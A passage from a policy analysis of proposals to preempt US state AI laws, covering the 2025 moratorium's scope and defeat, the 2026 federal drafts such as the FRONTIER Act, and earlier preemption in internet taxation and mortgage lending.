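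Some of Cantwell's other examples are weaker. She listed a 1981 Arkansas law among those at risk, which bars telemarketers from using machines that dial numbers and play a recording. A machine that works through a list of phone numbers doesn't predict or recommend anything, so it is hard to see how it would count as AI, even under the bill's broad definitions.

### Four laws under the three versions

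The table applies each version to Colorado's SB 24-205, Tennessee's voice law, a criminal ban on sexual deepfakes and an ordinary product liability suit. For the two Senate versions, the results hold only in states that the moratorium would have bound.

| Law | House bill, 22 May | Senate draft, 5 June | Blackburn–Cruz, 29 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's SB 24-205 | unenforceable for ten years | unenforceable for ten years | unenforceable for five years |
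| Tennessee's law on voice and likeness | uncertain | uncertain | on the exempt list, but would probably fail the burden test |
| Criminal ban on sexual deepfakes | enforceable | uncertain, especially if the law names AI | uncertain; laws on images of children are on the exempt list, subject to the burden test |
| Product liability suit | probably able to proceed | able to proceed | able to proceed unless the burden on AI is undue or disproportionate |

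Colorado's law is plainly not general law, because its duties apply only to those who develop or use AI systems. Haykel and MultiState both expected the moratorium to block it, and some of the moratorium's supporters wanted that. In a statement endorsing Cruz's provision, the Club for Growth, a conservative campaign group, said that states like California and Colorado should not "regulate AI to death". Even without a moratorium, a federal court blocked enforcement of Colorado's law in April 2026 after Elon Musk's company xAI sued (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

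Tennessee's law is harder to classify because it extended an older statute on the commercial use of people's names and likenesses. Haykel thought the outcome might depend on whether a court considered the whole statute or only the 2024 addition, which was a response to AI. Tennessee could also have argued that its law covers any simulation of a voice, regardless of the technology used. Under the House bill, any criminal penalties in the statute would have survived, but an artist's right to sue would have been in doubt.

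Whether a criminal ban on sexual deepfakes survived the Senate version would have depended largely on its wording. A state could have made a good case that a law was general if it covered every faked sexual image, including those made with ordinary editing software. The case would have been much weaker for a law that mentioned only AI. Under the compromise, a state might have defended a ban on deepfakes of adults as a law protecting a person's likeness, but the ban would still have had to pass the burden test.

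The product liability suit would have been the most likely to survive the moratorium, because someone injured by a defective AI-controlled machine would rely on the same rules as someone injured by a defective lawnmower. Defendants could still have invoked the House's condition about "comparable functions" or the burden test. Neither argument was likely to defeat an ordinary claim, but either could have made the lawsuit slower and more expensive.

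### Whether general law was enough

Supporters answered the claim about the moratorium's scope by pointing to laws it would have left alone. Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the 2026 preemption draft, told a House hearing in May 2025 that states could keep using consumer protection laws against AI fraud if those laws did not single out AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* gave a similar assurance about "tech-neutral" laws, such as those on consumer protection and intellectual property.

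This is mostly right as a reading of the bill, and it refutes the broadest claims about the ban's scope. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, for example, called the ban a "total suspension of all rules". Cantwell herself accepted that most of the content of state privacy laws would survive.

Some supporters understated how much state law the moratorium would have stopped. The American Innovators Network, which speaks for startups, claims in its fact sheet *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* that the ban applied only to laws that control the architecture, design or training of AI models, and that transparency requirements would remain enforceable. Neither the House nor the Senate text supports this. Both barred states from imposing documentation and data-handling requirements on AI, and Utah's rule that businesses disclose their chatbots regulates AI systems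 without regulating how they are trained. The National Retail Federation, another supporter, described the moratorium more accurately in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, where it welcomed a pause on existing and future laws "specifically targeting AI".

The civil society groups had given the supporters a better answer, that general law is hard to use without transparency rules. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act in 2024 to bar employers from using AI in ways that cause discrimination and to require them to tell employees when they use it for decisions such as hiring. Haykel expected the ban to void the amendment. The older parts of the Act would have remained, so someone turned down by a biased hiring program could still have sued for discrimination. But an applicant who does not know that a program made the decision is unlikely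 to sue over it.

Other general laws would have survived only in part. Cantwell listed 17 states whose privacy laws let consumers opt out of profiling, which usually means automated predictions about things like their health or finances. Haykel thought that a court might spare the opt-out in Texas, one of the 17, because the statute is mainly about privacy, but that the plain meaning of the moratorium favored preempting it. Texans could therefore have kept the right to have their personal data deleted but lost the right to opt out of profiling.

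### How many laws were at stake

Opponents and journalists often used numbers to describe the ban's scope. The Markup, a news site that is part of CalMatters, reported that 43 states had enacted 131 AI regulations since 2016, citing researchers at Stanford University. It said the moratorium would have threatened 20 existing California laws and 30 bills before the state's legislature. The libertarian magazine Reason gave a lower national figure in *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, reporting that nearly 100 state AI laws would remain in force after the Senate vote.

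None of these figures shows how many laws the ban would have stopped. The Stanford and Reason figures are totals of state AI laws, including any that the exceptions might have saved, such as criminal laws under the House bill or laws that help companies adopt AI. The California count comes closer because it covers only laws under threat, but The Markup does not explain how it decided which laws were threatened. In Haykel's view, at least one recent California law, on how state agencies use generative AI, would probably have survived. The 30 bills were not yet law, and legislators might have rejected some anyway.

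Supporters of the moratorium also used an inflated number. R Street warned of a patchwork of "over 1,000 AI-related laws", but MultiState's similar figure of 1,064, published in June, was a count of bills, most of which were unlikely to pass. Counts of bills also varied. According to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025), the Transparency Coalition had found nearly 600 in 45 states by mid-May.

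Haykel's paper is more useful than any of these totals because it assesses laws individually. It rates six of the 16 state laws it examines as likely to be void under the moratorium, eight as possibly void and two as unlikely to be void. The six are Colorado's law, two Illinois laws on hiring, Utah's disclosure rules and two California laws on transparency. None of the three child safety laws is among them, although MultiState thought laws on children's social media feeds were likely to be void.

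Haykel picked the 16 laws as illustrations, so they may not be typical, and Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the moratorium as drafted. Still, hardly anyone on either side disputed that the House ban would have blocked laws like the six. The scope claim is well supported for state laws that specifically restrain how private companies build or use AI. It is much less certain for child safety laws, and it is wrong if it means states would have lost all their consumer protection law.

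### The votes in the House and Senate

The full House never voted on the moratorium separately from the budget bill that contained it. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium along party lines, by 30 votes to 24 according to The Markup. Luz Rivas, a Democrat from California, tried to remove it before the bill reached the floor, but the Rules Committee rejected the attempt. On 22 May the House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. Members were deciding mainly on taxes and spending, so the vote is weak evidence of how many of them wanted to stop state AI laws.

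Republicans held 53 Senate seats, and Democrats were united against the provision. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Blackburn was one of four Republicans who had openly opposed it from the beginning. With the 47 senators on the Democratic side, they had 51 votes, just enough to remove it. If the compromise had won Blackburn over and nobody else had changed sides, the Senate would have split 50–50, and an amendment fails on a tie.

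Blackburn dropped the deal less than a day after making it and joined Cantwell in proposing to strike the moratorium. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that Cruz withdrew the compromise and blamed its failure on opponents ranging from China to a teachers' union leader. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz voted with the majority, and only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep the provision.

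By then the moratorium was almost certain to lose. Republicans who supported it had little to gain from voting for it, so their votes to strike it are poor evidence of what they thought of preemption. Tillis's vote is also hard to interpret, because he had already announced that he would vote against the whole budget bill (The Washington Times, 2025).

Not all the Republicans who objected to the moratorium objected to preemption. Some were worried about their states' internet grants, according to Axios (2025). Blackburn told a hearing in May that Congress could not call for a moratorium "until we pass something that is federally preemptive", so she was willing to override state law once there were federal rules to replace it. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, warned against treating the 99–1 vote as a measure of opposition to it, and attributed the defeat to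 the way Cruz had drafted the provision to fit the budget rules.

The vote would have been much closer if senators had kept to the positions they declared before the deal. The four Republicans Andrews counted would have made it about 51–49. MultiState named five with concerns, which would have made it 52–48 if all five had voted to strike.

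## Whether Congress would have replaced the state rules

The moratorium contained no federal rules on AI, so the unsettled part of the warning about a gap in oversight is the prediction that Congress would not have added any later. By October 2026, members of Congress, the White House and one AI company had put forward at least six more preemption proposals, which give some idea of which federal rules Congress might have accepted and how quickly.

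### The case for one national rule

Most AI products are the same in every state, so a developer that sells nationally has to follow every state's law. Complying with similar laws still costs money. California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report serious safety incidents, but California allows 15 days while the other two allow 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can fine one up to $3 million for repeat violations.

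So far the three state laws are largely compatible. A developer that always reports within 72 hours meets all three deadlines, and the transparency rules are nearly identical. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the most demanding state bills had failed and that the ones that passed mostly mirrored what companies already did. The cost argument is stronger for small companies. California's AB 2013 requires model developers to publish summaries of their training data, and it applies to startups and open-source projects as well as to Google.

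Supporters also argue that America is competing with China, and that rules which slow American developers help Chinese ones. A single large state could slow them, since a developer can't easily train a separate model for California. The White House made a related argument in March 2026, when it proposed that states should not regulate AI development at all. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* quotes the White House's reason, that development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. But competition with China is a reason to avoid burdensome rules from any government, so it favours federal rules over state ones only if Congress would write better or lighter rules than the states do.

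Bullock (2026), who opposes broad preemption, makes a good argument in *Congress Should Do Something* that Congress could write better rules than the states. He points out that the federal government has far more money and expertise for technical regulation than any state. In his example, a new Illinois law requires frontier developers to hire auditors who follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but it gives no state agency explicit power to define those standards. The developer also pays the auditor, so auditors will tend to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum requirements and revoke the licences of bad ones.

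Bullock sees a similar weakness in California's SB 53. Elon Musk's xAI complies by publishing a safety framework that covers the required topics only in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more. Bullock also thinks that AI could create serious national security problems within ten years, possibly within two. He thinks a competent regulator takes a long time to build, so he wants the federal government to start building one now. This is an argument for federal rules rather than for a moratorium.

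### Whether a pause would have helped Congress

The moratorium's supporters replied that a pause would give Congress time to write one standard. State legislatures usually move faster than Congress. If they keep legislating while Congress deliberates, companies will have built their compliance systems around state law by the time a federal bill is ready, and each state will have its own law to defend. On this view, a national rule is easier to agree on before that happens.

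Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a three-year ban in their draft of June 2026. Trahan's office explained in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the expiry date would force Congress "to remain engaged on this issue". A ten-year ban, by contrast, would have put very little pressure on anyone during its first several years.

The main argument against a pause is that it would have removed the AI industry's reason to bargain. A company facing many state laws may accept a federal law with real duties if it replaces them. Once Congress has removed the state laws without imposing duties in return, the company has much less to gain from a federal law and can oppose it. Opposition is usually enough to block a bill in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. Under the moratorium, people who wanted no AI regulation would only have had to prevent Congress from acting.

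Even under the moratorium, companies would have had some reasons to want a federal law. They might have wanted one to reassure customers, or to protect themselves from lawsuits under general law, which the moratorium mostly left in place. Anthropic was asking for a federal transparency standard while the moratorium was before Congress. So the moratorium would have weakened the industry's incentive to bargain but not removed it.

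Obernolte's history fits the bargaining argument fairly well. He supported the moratorium in 2025. According to Bullock, he then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill, and he won Trahan's support only by agreeing to substantial federal duties on developers. If the moratorium had become law, he would already have had preemption and would not have needed to offer anything for it.

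The state laws also seem to have saved Congress time. Bullock found that some transparency provisions in the Obernolte–Trahan draft came almost word for word from SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed three months after the moratorium's defeat. Under the House version of the moratorium, California might well not have bothered to pass SB 53, and Congress would have had to write those provisions itself, without any state's experience to draw on.

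### The defence bill and the White House framework

When House Republican leaders revived the ban for the defence bill in November 2025, they had not settled which state laws it would cover. Some Republicans wanted to spare laws that protect children or prevent fraud, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. House Democrats complained that the plan offered no meaningful federal protections in return. Republican leaders dropped it in early December.

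Part of the AI industry was still trying to defeat state regulation rather than bargain for its removal. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives, planned to spend many millions of dollars on advertisements against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws a few days after the defence bill plan failed. In March 2026, the White House followed it with a four-page framework of recommendations to Congress. Biometric Update reports that the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to replace them with a minimally burdensome national standard. States would keep their general laws, including those on fraud, consumer protection and children. They would also keep control over where companies build data centres and over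 their own use of AI in policing and schools.

The administration's March 2026 proposal was more generous to the states than the 2025 moratorium. But it offered little to replace state laws on frontier AI because, as an article in Just Security noted, the White House was also discouraging federal oversight of model development. For frontier developers, the proposal fairly closely matched the warning that preemption would leave a gap in oversight.

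### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026, titled the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, was very different. It ran to 269 pages and had three sponsors from each party. Most of it dealt with subjects such as education, research and layoffs, but it also set out detailed duties for frontier developers.

Those duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold the state laws use. The draft imposed most of them on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company would have to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. Roll Call reports that the draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The company would also have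 to publish a report on each new model's risks and intended uses when it released the model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people were in imminent danger.

The company would have to hire a licensed outside auditor within a year of enactment and then every six months. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that auditors could see unredacted documents and would have to assess both whether the company had followed the law and whether its safety measures were adequate. Breaking the rules could cost up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could enforce the rules alongside the federal government, and Trahan's office presented this as a protection in case the federal government neglected its job.

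The sponsors chose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, to run the system, and proposed raising its budget from $15 million to $100 million a year. But CAISI answers to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who, Bullock notes, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. A federal regulator that didn't enforce its rules would leave much the same gap as having no rules, except that a later administration could start enforcing them without asking Congress.

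In return, the draft barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, meaning that similar federal duties would replace them. It said the draft would also preempt California's AB 2013, on training data, and the part of SB 942 that requires companies with more than a million monthly users to mark images, audio and video made by AI. Although the draft contained many federal duties, it replaced that marking requirement with voluntary standards.

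People disagree about how many other state laws the draft would have stopped. The sponsors' definition of development included choosing what to train a model for, training and fine-tuning it, and testing it before release. The draft left states free to regulate how companies offer and use AI after that. But many laws regulate both development and use. If a state forbids chatbots from discussing self-harm with children, and a company can comply only by retraining its model, a court would have to decide whether the law regulates the chatbot or its development.

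Bullock expected courts to look at a law's effect rather than its wording. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which California had tried to control slaughterhouse practices by banning the sale of the resulting meat. The Supreme Court held that the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow. Otherwise, a state could have imposed any rule it liked by describing it as a rule about sales. By the same reasoning, Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly preempt Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material and Colorado's SB 189, a milder law that replaced SB 24-205. The draft contained no child safety rules to replace the Texas ban.

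The Future of Privacy Forum was less certain. It expected a law about how companies offer chatbots to the public to survive more easily than one requiring changes to training. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so no court has ruled on what it means.

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He worried mainly that the ban would block the stronger laws he expected states to pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as AI became more capable. He also noted that the draft required companies to hire auditors but did not clearly require them to fix the problems the auditors found. Trahan's office had indicated that it might correct this.

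Tech companies praised the draft's bar on state regulation and consumer groups criticised it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), however, lists industry groups among the draft's opponents, along with civil society and labour groups. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who had been open to a targeted preemption bill in 2025, told Roll Call that the draft turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling.

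Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The Obernolte–Trahan draft probably met that test for catastrophic risk, at least compared with the state laws of mid-2026. It did not meet it for the marking of AI images or, on Bullock's reading, for child safety.

### A formal bill in July

On 23 July, the same six members introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It drew on the draft's rules for frontier developers, including the audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said it would cover only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models (The Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced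 AI*, 2026). Congressman Jay Obernolte's office presented the bill's uniform standard as a way "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations".

The sponsors added an important federal power to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to a summary by BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which went further than any of the duties described in June. The sponsors also narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk slightly by requiring the harm to come from "a single incident". California, New York and Illinois have the same requirement, but the June draft did not.

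They also changed what states would lose. BillTrack50 says the bill would preempt new state duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but leave states their powers to protect consumers and minors. This is close to the exchange Bullock had called a very reasonable compromise, in which each federal rule displaces only state rules on the same subject. But Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that loose drafting might let companies apply the preemption clause to laws that protect patients and consumers.

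Americans for Responsible Innovation had two stronger objections. The bill's preemption clause has no expiry date, so states would lose these powers permanently unless Congress changed the law. The clause would also take effect immediately, while the group expected the market for licensed auditors to take years to develop. Until then, the largest developers would be free of state audit rules, with no working federal replacement. This gap is a smaller version of the one opponents predicted in 2025, and Congress could fix it fairly easily by delaying preemption until the auditors are ready.

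Congress has made little progress with the bill. *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, 2026), a record of the bill's history into September, lists only its introduction and its referral to two House committees on the same day. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Later that month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) described a "relatively toothless measure" on electricity costs as the only AI legislation Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections.

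### The Senate and Anthropic drafts

In September, senators were working on a bill that might go further than the House one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on its terms, which was based on interviews with two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but no text had appeared by mid-September, so it is impossible to say which ones.

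The negotiators were Ted Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In June 2025 Cruz had championed a ban on state rules with no federal duties attached, but fifteen months later he was negotiating over a federal power to stop companies from releasing their products. The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety bills.

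On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let outside evaluators work without a licence. It would also let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas under the Senate draft the government could act first and the company would have to sue. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, though the company said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

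Anthropic's draft shows at least one large developer offering to accept federal duties in a bill that would also remove some state ones. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the industry, because Anthropic already wanted a federal standard before the moratorium failed.

| Proposal | Length of ban | State laws covered | Federal duties on developers | Fate by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
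| Moratorium, May–July 2025 | ten years, later five | most laws specific to AI | none | removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| Defence bill, November–December 2025 | not settled | not settled | none announced | dropped by Republican leaders |
| White House framework, March 2026 | not specified | laws on AI development and others that impose "undue burdens" | a minimal national standard, not spelled out | recommendations only |
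| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | three years | laws "specifically regulating" model development | safety plans, incident reports, outside audits | discussion draft, partly turned into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | permanent | laws on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | similar to the June draft, plus emergency orders against models | introduced but not passed |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | not reported | state AI laws, extent not reported | duty of care, government power to block models | not passed |
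| Anthropic draft, October 2026 | not reported | some state laws | outside evaluation, power to block models through a court | under revision, not passed |

Of the six proposals after the moratorium, only the FRONTIER Act appears to have been introduced as a bill, and Congress has passed none of them.

The prediction that the ban would come back held up well. Within six months of losing, its supporters tried again in the defence bill and then by executive order. It is less clear whether the proposals of summer 2026 also count. They would all displace state law, and opponents such as the 203 state legislators who wrote in June treated them as the same fight. But the 2025 prediction was about a ban with no federal rules, and at least one of the 2026 proposals would let the government suspend a dangerous model.

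### What the midterms change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Bills that have not become law by then will lapse, including the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors would have to reintroduce. Republicans keep their majorities until January and could in theory attach a ban on state AI rules to a late bill, as they tried to do in 2025.

After that, a ban like the 2025 moratorium will be much harder to pass, because Republicans will no longer have even the simple majority that a budget bill needs. A ban without federal duties would then need many Democratic votes, and almost no Democrats have supported one.

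Congress could still preempt state laws in exchange for federal rules after the elections. Trahan and two other Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and Klobuchar was negotiating over a Senate bill that would override state laws. But the new majority may ask for more. Bullock quotes the Democratic House AI Commission's statement that the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Democrats will also still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

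### How pessimistic the gap claim was

The best evidence for the claim that preemption would leave a gap is that Congress passed no general AI law between May 2025 and early December 2026. It did pass at least one narrower law, the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. That act made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, but it contains nothing like Colorado's rules on automated decisions or California's on frontier models. The accord that AI companies signed with Trump in September 2026 is voluntary.

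This is still a short record for judging a ten-year prediction. If Congress had, for illustration, a 10% chance each year of passing a national AI standard, the chance that it would pass nothing in the 17 months after the Senate vote would be about 86%, so its inaction is hardly surprising. But its chance of passing a standard within ten years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the moratorium had weakened the incentive to bargain and halved the yearly chance to 5%, the ten-year chance would fall to about 40%. The ten-year estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the bargaining argument is right.

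The proposals of 2026 could be evidence that the warning of a gap in oversight was too pessimistic. By the autumn, members of both parties were drafting federal duties for frontier developers that were in some respects stronger than those in any state law. Opponents of the moratorium could reply that this happened only because they had defeated it. After that defeat, supporters of preemption needed Democratic votes and had to offer something in return.

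The timing only partly supports the opponents. For eight months after the Senate vote, the defence bill plan and the White House framework included few or no federal duties. The detailed proposals came after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. Trahan wrote that she supported a federal bill because of Mythos, and the White House, which had dismissed such risks for months, set up a voluntary testing programme in early June. These events could all have happened with the moratorium in force.

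Congress probably became interested in federal rules for frontier AI more because of Mythos than because of the moratorium's defeat. The defeat helps explain why the sponsors paired those rules with preemption and why they had state laws to copy. Obernolte had also been looking for a Democratic partner for months, so fear of Mythos was not the only reason the bargaining began.

Congress had not passed a federal standard by December 2026, despite that alarm, a bipartisan bill and an industry willing to accept some duties in exchange for preemption. Under the moratorium, it would have had the same alarm but less to bargain with, and probably no state frontier laws to copy. The gap would therefore probably have lasted at least until December 2026. It is much less certain that the gap would have lasted ten years, and the detailed bills of 2026 are a reason to doubt it.

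## What happened when earlier federal laws displaced state rules

The 2025 moratorium never took effect, so the closest evidence of what such a ban does comes from other industries. Between 1998 and 2004, the federal government displaced state rules on internet taxes, mortgage lending and junk email, and enough time has passed to see the effects.

### Internet taxes

By 1998 some states were taxing the monthly fee for internet access. That October, Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred state and local governments from taxing access for three years. It also barred them from taxing online commerce more heavily than other commerce and from taxing the same online sale twice. Stupak (2015) explains in *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* that states already taxing access could continue. Congress did not replace the state taxes with a federal one, because it wanted internet access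 to go untaxed.

Congress then renewed the ban at least eight times. President George W. Bush signed the 2007 renewal on 31 October, a day before the ban was due to expire (The Tax Adviser, 2015). In 2015 alone, Congress extended it three times through spending bills, once for only 11 days (Congressional Research Service, *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*, 2015). In February 2016, Congress made the ban permanent as part of a trade bill, which also required the states that had kept their old taxes to stop collecting them by the end of June 2020 (Mondaq, *President Obama Signs Legislation Making Internet Tax Freedom Act Permanent*, 2016).

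Opponents of the tax ban complained that it cost states revenue and treated similar services unequally. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should End, Not Extend, the Ban on State and Local Taxation* urged Congress to let the states decide. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* (2021) found that courts had interpreted the ban narrowly when companies used it to challenge state taxes.

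Supporters of AI preemption often cite this law. Ted Cruz compared the AI moratorium to it, according to the National Law Review's *Necessary Standard or Federal Overreach*, and Americans for Tax Reform asked Congress in *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's A.I. Moratorium* to treat AI regulation as it had treated internet taxes. An opinion article in The Washington Times had made the same comparison in September 2024. It described the 1998 law as binding "any state or federal agency", but the text in the Multistate Tax Commission's *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2023) bars only states and their subdivisions from imposing the taxes.

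Opponents reject the comparison, and they have the stronger argument. The Center for American Progress points out that the 1998 law dealt with one well-defined activity, whereas the moratorium covered almost any regulation of AI. Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws Is Overbroad, Unproductive and Likely Unconstitutional* also calls the precedent a poor fit, though it overstates the 1998 law's reach by describing it as a ban on taxing internet transactions. States could still tax online purchases if they did not single them out.

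Congress also let existing internet taxes stand at first, while the AI moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws they already had. An untaxed internet connection does not injure anyone, so it mattered little that Congress did not replace the taxes. The tax ban is better evidence of how long a temporary ban can last than of whether a ban on safety rules would be harmless.

### Mortgage lending by national banks

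American banks can choose a state or a national charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks, but until 2004 these banks also had to follow many state lending laws.

North Carolina passed the first comprehensive state law against predatory lending in 1999, and about 20 states had strong laws by 2007. These laws restricted loan terms that often get borrowers into trouble, such as prepayment penalties, which charge people for paying off a mortgage early, and balloon payments, large sums due at the end of a loan. Many also required lenders to check that a borrower could afford to repay. A 1994 federal law covered some of the same practices, but its price thresholds were so high that it reached only about 1% of subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit). According to McCoy, Congress did nothing more about predatory lending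 during the subprime boom, and lenders turned to federal preemption to escape the state laws.

In January 2004 the OCC exempted national banks and their subsidiaries from most state laws on mortgage lending. Its reasons, set out in *Bank Activities and Operations; Real Estate Lending and Appraisals* (2004), resemble the current case against a patchwork of AI laws. Six banks had reported spending about $44 million to prepare for a single California law on credit card warnings. The OCC also wrote that Georgia's lending law had caused investors to stop buying certain mortgages from the state. Like the AI moratorium, the exemption left general law in place. States could still apply their laws on contracts, injuries and crime if these affected banking only incidentally.

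The OCC replaced the state rules with two federal standards. National banks could not make consumer loans based mainly on what they would recover by foreclosing, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay, and they could not use unfair or deceptive practices. The OCC saw no need for more, calling evidence of predatory lending by national banks "scant". Nearly two dozen state attorneys general had given this view some support when they recently told a court that such abuses were largely confined to lenders other than banks. But the exemption gave those lenders a good reason to join a national bank, and national banks did buy independent mortgage companies.

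Because the rule exempted some lenders and not others, economists could compare the two groups. Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010), in *The Preemption Effect*, studied about 1.1 million mortgages made between 2002 and 2006. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. They compared national banks with independent mortgage companies, which still had to obey state law. They made this comparison before and after the rule, in states with and without strong lending laws, and adjusted for borrowers' credit scores, local house prices and unemployment.

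The clearest effect was on fixed-rate refinancing loans. Before the rule, the odds that a national bank's loan would default were 35% lower in states with strong laws than in other states. Afterwards they were only 14% lower, a rise of about 32% in the relative odds (0.86 ÷ 0.653). The relative odds also rose by about 10% for loans from independent mortgage companies. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 leaves an increase of 20%, which Ding and colleagues attribute to preemption.

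They found little or no effect on other loans. For adjustable-rate refinancing, the increase was about 1% for loans made in 2004 and zero for later ones. National banks' home purchase loans did no worse than those of independent companies, perhaps because many state laws restricted purchase loans only lightly. Adjustable-rate loans also failed most often. More than a quarter became seriously delinquent, compared with about 12% of fixed-rate loans. The study is therefore decent evidence that preemption made one kind of mortgage riskier, but much weaker evidence that it contributed much to the foreclosure crisis.

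A Columbia Law School programme for state attorneys general funded the research, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *New Study Finds that Preemption Resulted in More Defaults and Riskier Lending* (2010). Attorneys general had an obvious interest in the result, but a second group of economists reached a similar conclusion with different data. *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015) examined the terms of close to 7 million loans. It compared lenders in the same county and month, so differences in local demand could not explain the results. After the rule, national banks became about 14% more likely than other lenders to include a prepayment penalty, a large change given that only about 30% of all the loans had one.

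Di Maggio and colleagues also found that the exemption affected lenders it did not cover. In counties where national banks had a large share of the market, their rivals began making more of the risky loans that state law still allowed, such as mortgages that are interest-only at first. The rivals' loans in these counties became 3.5% more likely to default. The published version, *Partial deregulation and competition* (2019), also reports both the increase in prepayment penalties and the response of rivals. If independent mortgage companies were among those rivals, Ding and colleagues were comparing national banks with lenders that the exemption had also made riskier, and their 20% figure may be too low.

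Neither study identifies preemption as a leading cause of the 2008 financial crisis. Di Maggio and colleagues estimated that preemption's direct effect on national banks explained only about 10% of the growth in predatory loan terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Banking Law* notes that some commentators dismiss preemption's role because national banks made only a small share of subprime loans. But the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, reports in *Allowing National Banks to Ignore State Lending Laws Encouraged Risky Lending* that this share rose from 9% to 20% between 2004 and 2007 in the states whose stricter laws had previously bound these banks.

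Congress narrowed the exemption only after the financial crisis, in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, more than six years after the OCC adopted it. The Obama administration had wanted to end the preemption of state consumer laws for national banks altogether, but neither chamber agreed. Under the act, a state consumer finance law does not apply to national banks if it discriminates against them, "prevents or significantly interferes with" their powers, or is preempted by another federal law. The OCC has to judge interference case by case, support its decision with substantial evidence and review it every five years. Congress also ended the exemption for banks' subsidiaries, which the Supreme Court had upheld in 2007.

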